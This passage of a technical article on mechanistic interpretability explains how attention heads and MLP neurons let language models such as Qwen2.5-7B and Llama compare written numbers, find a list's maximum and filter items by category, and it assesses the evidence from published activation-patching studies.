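$$s = c\,(\log_{10} r + \log_{10} u)$$

Measured in metres, 110 cm gives $2.04 - 2 = 0.04$ and 1.2 m gives $0.08 + 0 = 0.08$, so $c$ must be about 26 for their scores to differ by 1. The two weights must also match closely, because a head that gave the numeral 2% more weight than the unit would score 110 cm higher. The premise that a length-ranking head's keys contain the relevant size is therefore demanding, and the numeral's size alone would often give the wrong ranking.

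### How Qwen2.5-7B compares two numbers

Hindupur and colleagues give the most complete account of how a pretrained model compares written numbers. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B with one solved example and the start of a sentence such as "The maximum of 47 and 30 is". The model completed the sentence correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers.

By layer 13, the vector at each number's last digit encodes the number's size along a single direction. In layer 14, an attention head copies the first number's size to the second number's position through the value vector. The head attends to the first number regardless of that number's size, so its query-key product doesn't select tokens by size.

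The second number's size is already at that position, along a nearly perpendicular direction, so the two simply add up:

$$x = f_1(y_1)\,v_1 + f_2(y_2)\,v_2$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ increase nonlinearly with the numbers. Each pair of numbers becomes a point on a plane, and a line separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest. Haiku arranges the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in much the same way.

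Twelve MLP neurons do much of the comparing. Six in layer 14 each respond to only some pairs of numbers, such as those where one number falls in a certain range or the two are close together. Six in layer 15 combine these results. Several of the layer 15 neurons respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively when it is smaller, over the whole range. The result of the comparison then lies along a single direction.

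To test these steps, Hindupur and colleagues ran the model on one pair, such as 99 and 61, and copied part of its activations into a run on 12 and 61. When this worked, the model answered 12, which is neither the larger number in its own pair nor the 99 from the first run. The comparison evidently produces the position of the larger number, which the model then uses to look up the answer. Here the copied activations indicated the first position, so the model repeated the digits it found there.

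The table shows how often copying each part produced the predicted answer, depending on which number differed between the runs:

| Copied part | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Size direction at the first number | 94% | not tested |
| Size direction in the copying head's output | 46% | 0% |
| Size direction at the second number | 0% | 79% |
| The plane with both sizes | 81% | 94% |
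| Result direction after the comparison | 100% | 65% |

When they held the 12 neurons at their old values, copying the plane had much less effect.

One result fits this account less well. Copying the entire vector at the first number, which includes the size direction, produced the predicted answer in only 0.3% of cases. An algorithm found that direction by searching for whatever best changed the answer, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that such searches can find shortcuts. But the direction closely follows the number's size, and the copying head and the neurons also fit the account.

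The interventions show that these parts are enough to change an answer, but the model may also reach the same result in other ways. The numbers in every intervention pair had different first digits and differed by at least ten, so it remains unclear how Qwen distinguishes 57 from 58.

### A flag for the largest number so far

With three numbers, a head could rank all the keys by size and copy the top one, as in the max-of-K models. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen does most of the work earlier. At each number $y_t$, it computes a flag that marks whether this is the largest number so far:

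$$\alpha_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_t = \max(y_1, \dots, y_t) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first number is always the largest so far, so its flag is 1. The numbers 12, 47, 30 have the flags 1, 1, 0.

The model computes the later flags much as it compares pairs. At the third number, for instance, two heads in layer 14 bring in the sizes of the first and second numbers. The three sizes add up along separate directions, and MLP neurons write the flag into layer 15. If the flag is 0, that position doesn't record which earlier number was larger.

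The latest number with a flag of 1 is always the maximum. It is larger than everything before it, and if any later number were larger, the first such number would also have a flag of 1, so this one would not be the latest. Once the flags are set, the maximum can therefore be found by searching for the latest 1 instead of comparing sizes.

In layer 20, one head attends from the end of the prompt to the number that is the answer. How the head finds that number is an open question. Hindupur and colleagues hypothesize that the model checks the flags from last to first and stops at the first 1 it reaches.

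An attention head scores all keys at once, so it can't check them in sequence. It could get the same result with the score for the latest match, which adds a match margin for the flag to a slope over positions. In these prompts, neighbouring numbers are four tokens apart. With a slope of 0.75 per token and a margin of 9, the scores are:

| Numbers | Flags | Scores | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 47, 30 | 1, 1, 0 | 9, 12, 6 | 47 |
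| 47, 12, 30 | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 3, 6 | 47 |
| 12, 30, 47 | 1, 1, 1 | 9, 12, 15 | 47 |

In each row, the 47 gets 95% of the attention that the three numbers share. A list of 20 numbers would need a margin of about 60 for the same slope.

Other mechanisms would produce the same attention pattern. For example, the flags may lie along different directions at different positions. The query could then give the third number's flag more weight than the second's without a positional term. This is easy for three numbers, but a long list would need a separate direction for every position.

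The head in layer 20 might still rank the numbers by size. Copying flags between runs shifted the model's output scores, which is evidence against this because it shows that later layers use the flags. But the shifts almost never changed the answer when the first or second number was the one that differed. Hindupur and colleagues also measured the effect on the output, not on this head's attention. One could distinguish the explanations by reversing a flag without changing the number's size and checking where the head attends.

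### Heads that filter a list by category

Other experiments come closer to testing the query-key product itself. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list of items followed by a request, such as to find the fruit. In certain middle-layer heads, the query at the end of the prompt represents the requested category, and each item's key represents what the item is. These heads attend to the matching items.

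In one test, the attention heads' queries from a prompt about fruit were inserted into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. The model then chose the fruit in 86% of cases. Only the queries changed, so the effect must come from how these heads score keys. The same heads also worked for people's professions (84%) and partly for nationalities (50%), but hardly at all for rhymes (4%).

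Size is a matter of degree, unlike membership in a category such as fruit. To pick out numbers above 50, a head's attention score would need a threshold, and to pick out the largest number, the score would need to rise with size. The same intervention could test for both. For example, one could insert the queries from a prompt that asks for the largest number into a prompt that asks for the smallest, and see whether attention moves from the smallest number to the largest.

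The order of the prompt could matter for such a test. When the request came before the list, inserting new queries worked poorly, and the model relied more on a second method, in which it checks each item while reading the list and stores a flag at that item.

Qwen's prompts also mention the maximum before the numbers, so the model can compute its flags while processing the list. If the request came only after the list, the model would process the numbers without information about whether the task called for the largest, the smallest or neither. Prompts with the request at the end are therefore a more promising place to look for a head that ranks keys by size.

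### The closest claim to a size-ranking head

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, come closest to reporting pretrained heads that score keys by the size of a written number. They showed the model eight earlier attempts at a task, each followed by a numerical grade, and asked for an attempt that would get a higher grade. For every head, they measured the rank correlation between the grades and the query-key products at the grade tokens.

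In Llama 3 8B, 12 heads had a correlation above 0.6, and the highest reached 0.72. In Llama 3 70B, 31 heads did. Most of these heads were in the middle and late layers, where probes also read the grades best. The premise that the keys contain the number's size therefore looks sound here.

But the prompts list the attempts in ascending order of grade, so a head that only scores recent tokens higher would rank all eight attempts by grade and have a correlation of exactly 1.

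As a control, Kaneko and Baldwin shuffled the grades among the attempts, and the correlation for these heads fell to 0.03. They conclude that the heads follow the grades and not the positions. Whether this is right depends on which grades they used to calculate the new correlation:

| Grades in the calculation | Head that prefers recent tokens | Head that ranks by grade |
|---|---|---|
| The original ones | Stays high | Falls to about 0 |
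| The shuffled ones in the prompt | Falls to about 0 | Stays high |

With the original grades, the drop supports their conclusion. With the shuffled ones, it would point to recency instead. Their description fits either reading.

A regression predicted each head's attention from the grade, the position and the attempt's similarity to the query. In the selected heads, the grade had by far the largest weight. However, grade and position rise together in the sorted prompts, so the regression can separate their effects only because the gaps between grades are uneven.

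Another of their results is harder to explain by recency. On a reading comprehension task, the correlation between grades and attention was 0.45, but it fell to 0.04 when the prompt omitted the grades. If the attempts were still in ascending order, a preference for recent tokens should still have produced a correlation. This measurement averages over all heads and layers, though, so it doesn't identify any head that ranks by size.

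The selected heads affect the model's behaviour. Normally, the model raises the probability of high-graded attempts more than that of low-graded ones. Halving the selected heads' outputs weakened this relationship by 31 to 42%, depending on the model, compared with at most 4% for randomly chosen heads. But this intervention changes how much a head contributes after it has attended, so it can't show why the head attends where it does.

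Putting the attempts in random order would help distinguish a head that ranks by grade from one that attends mostly to recent tokens, because only the first head's attention would still correlate with the grades in the prompt. Swapping just two grades and leaving everything else in place would be a stricter test. If the head ranks by grade, its attention should move to the larger number's new position.
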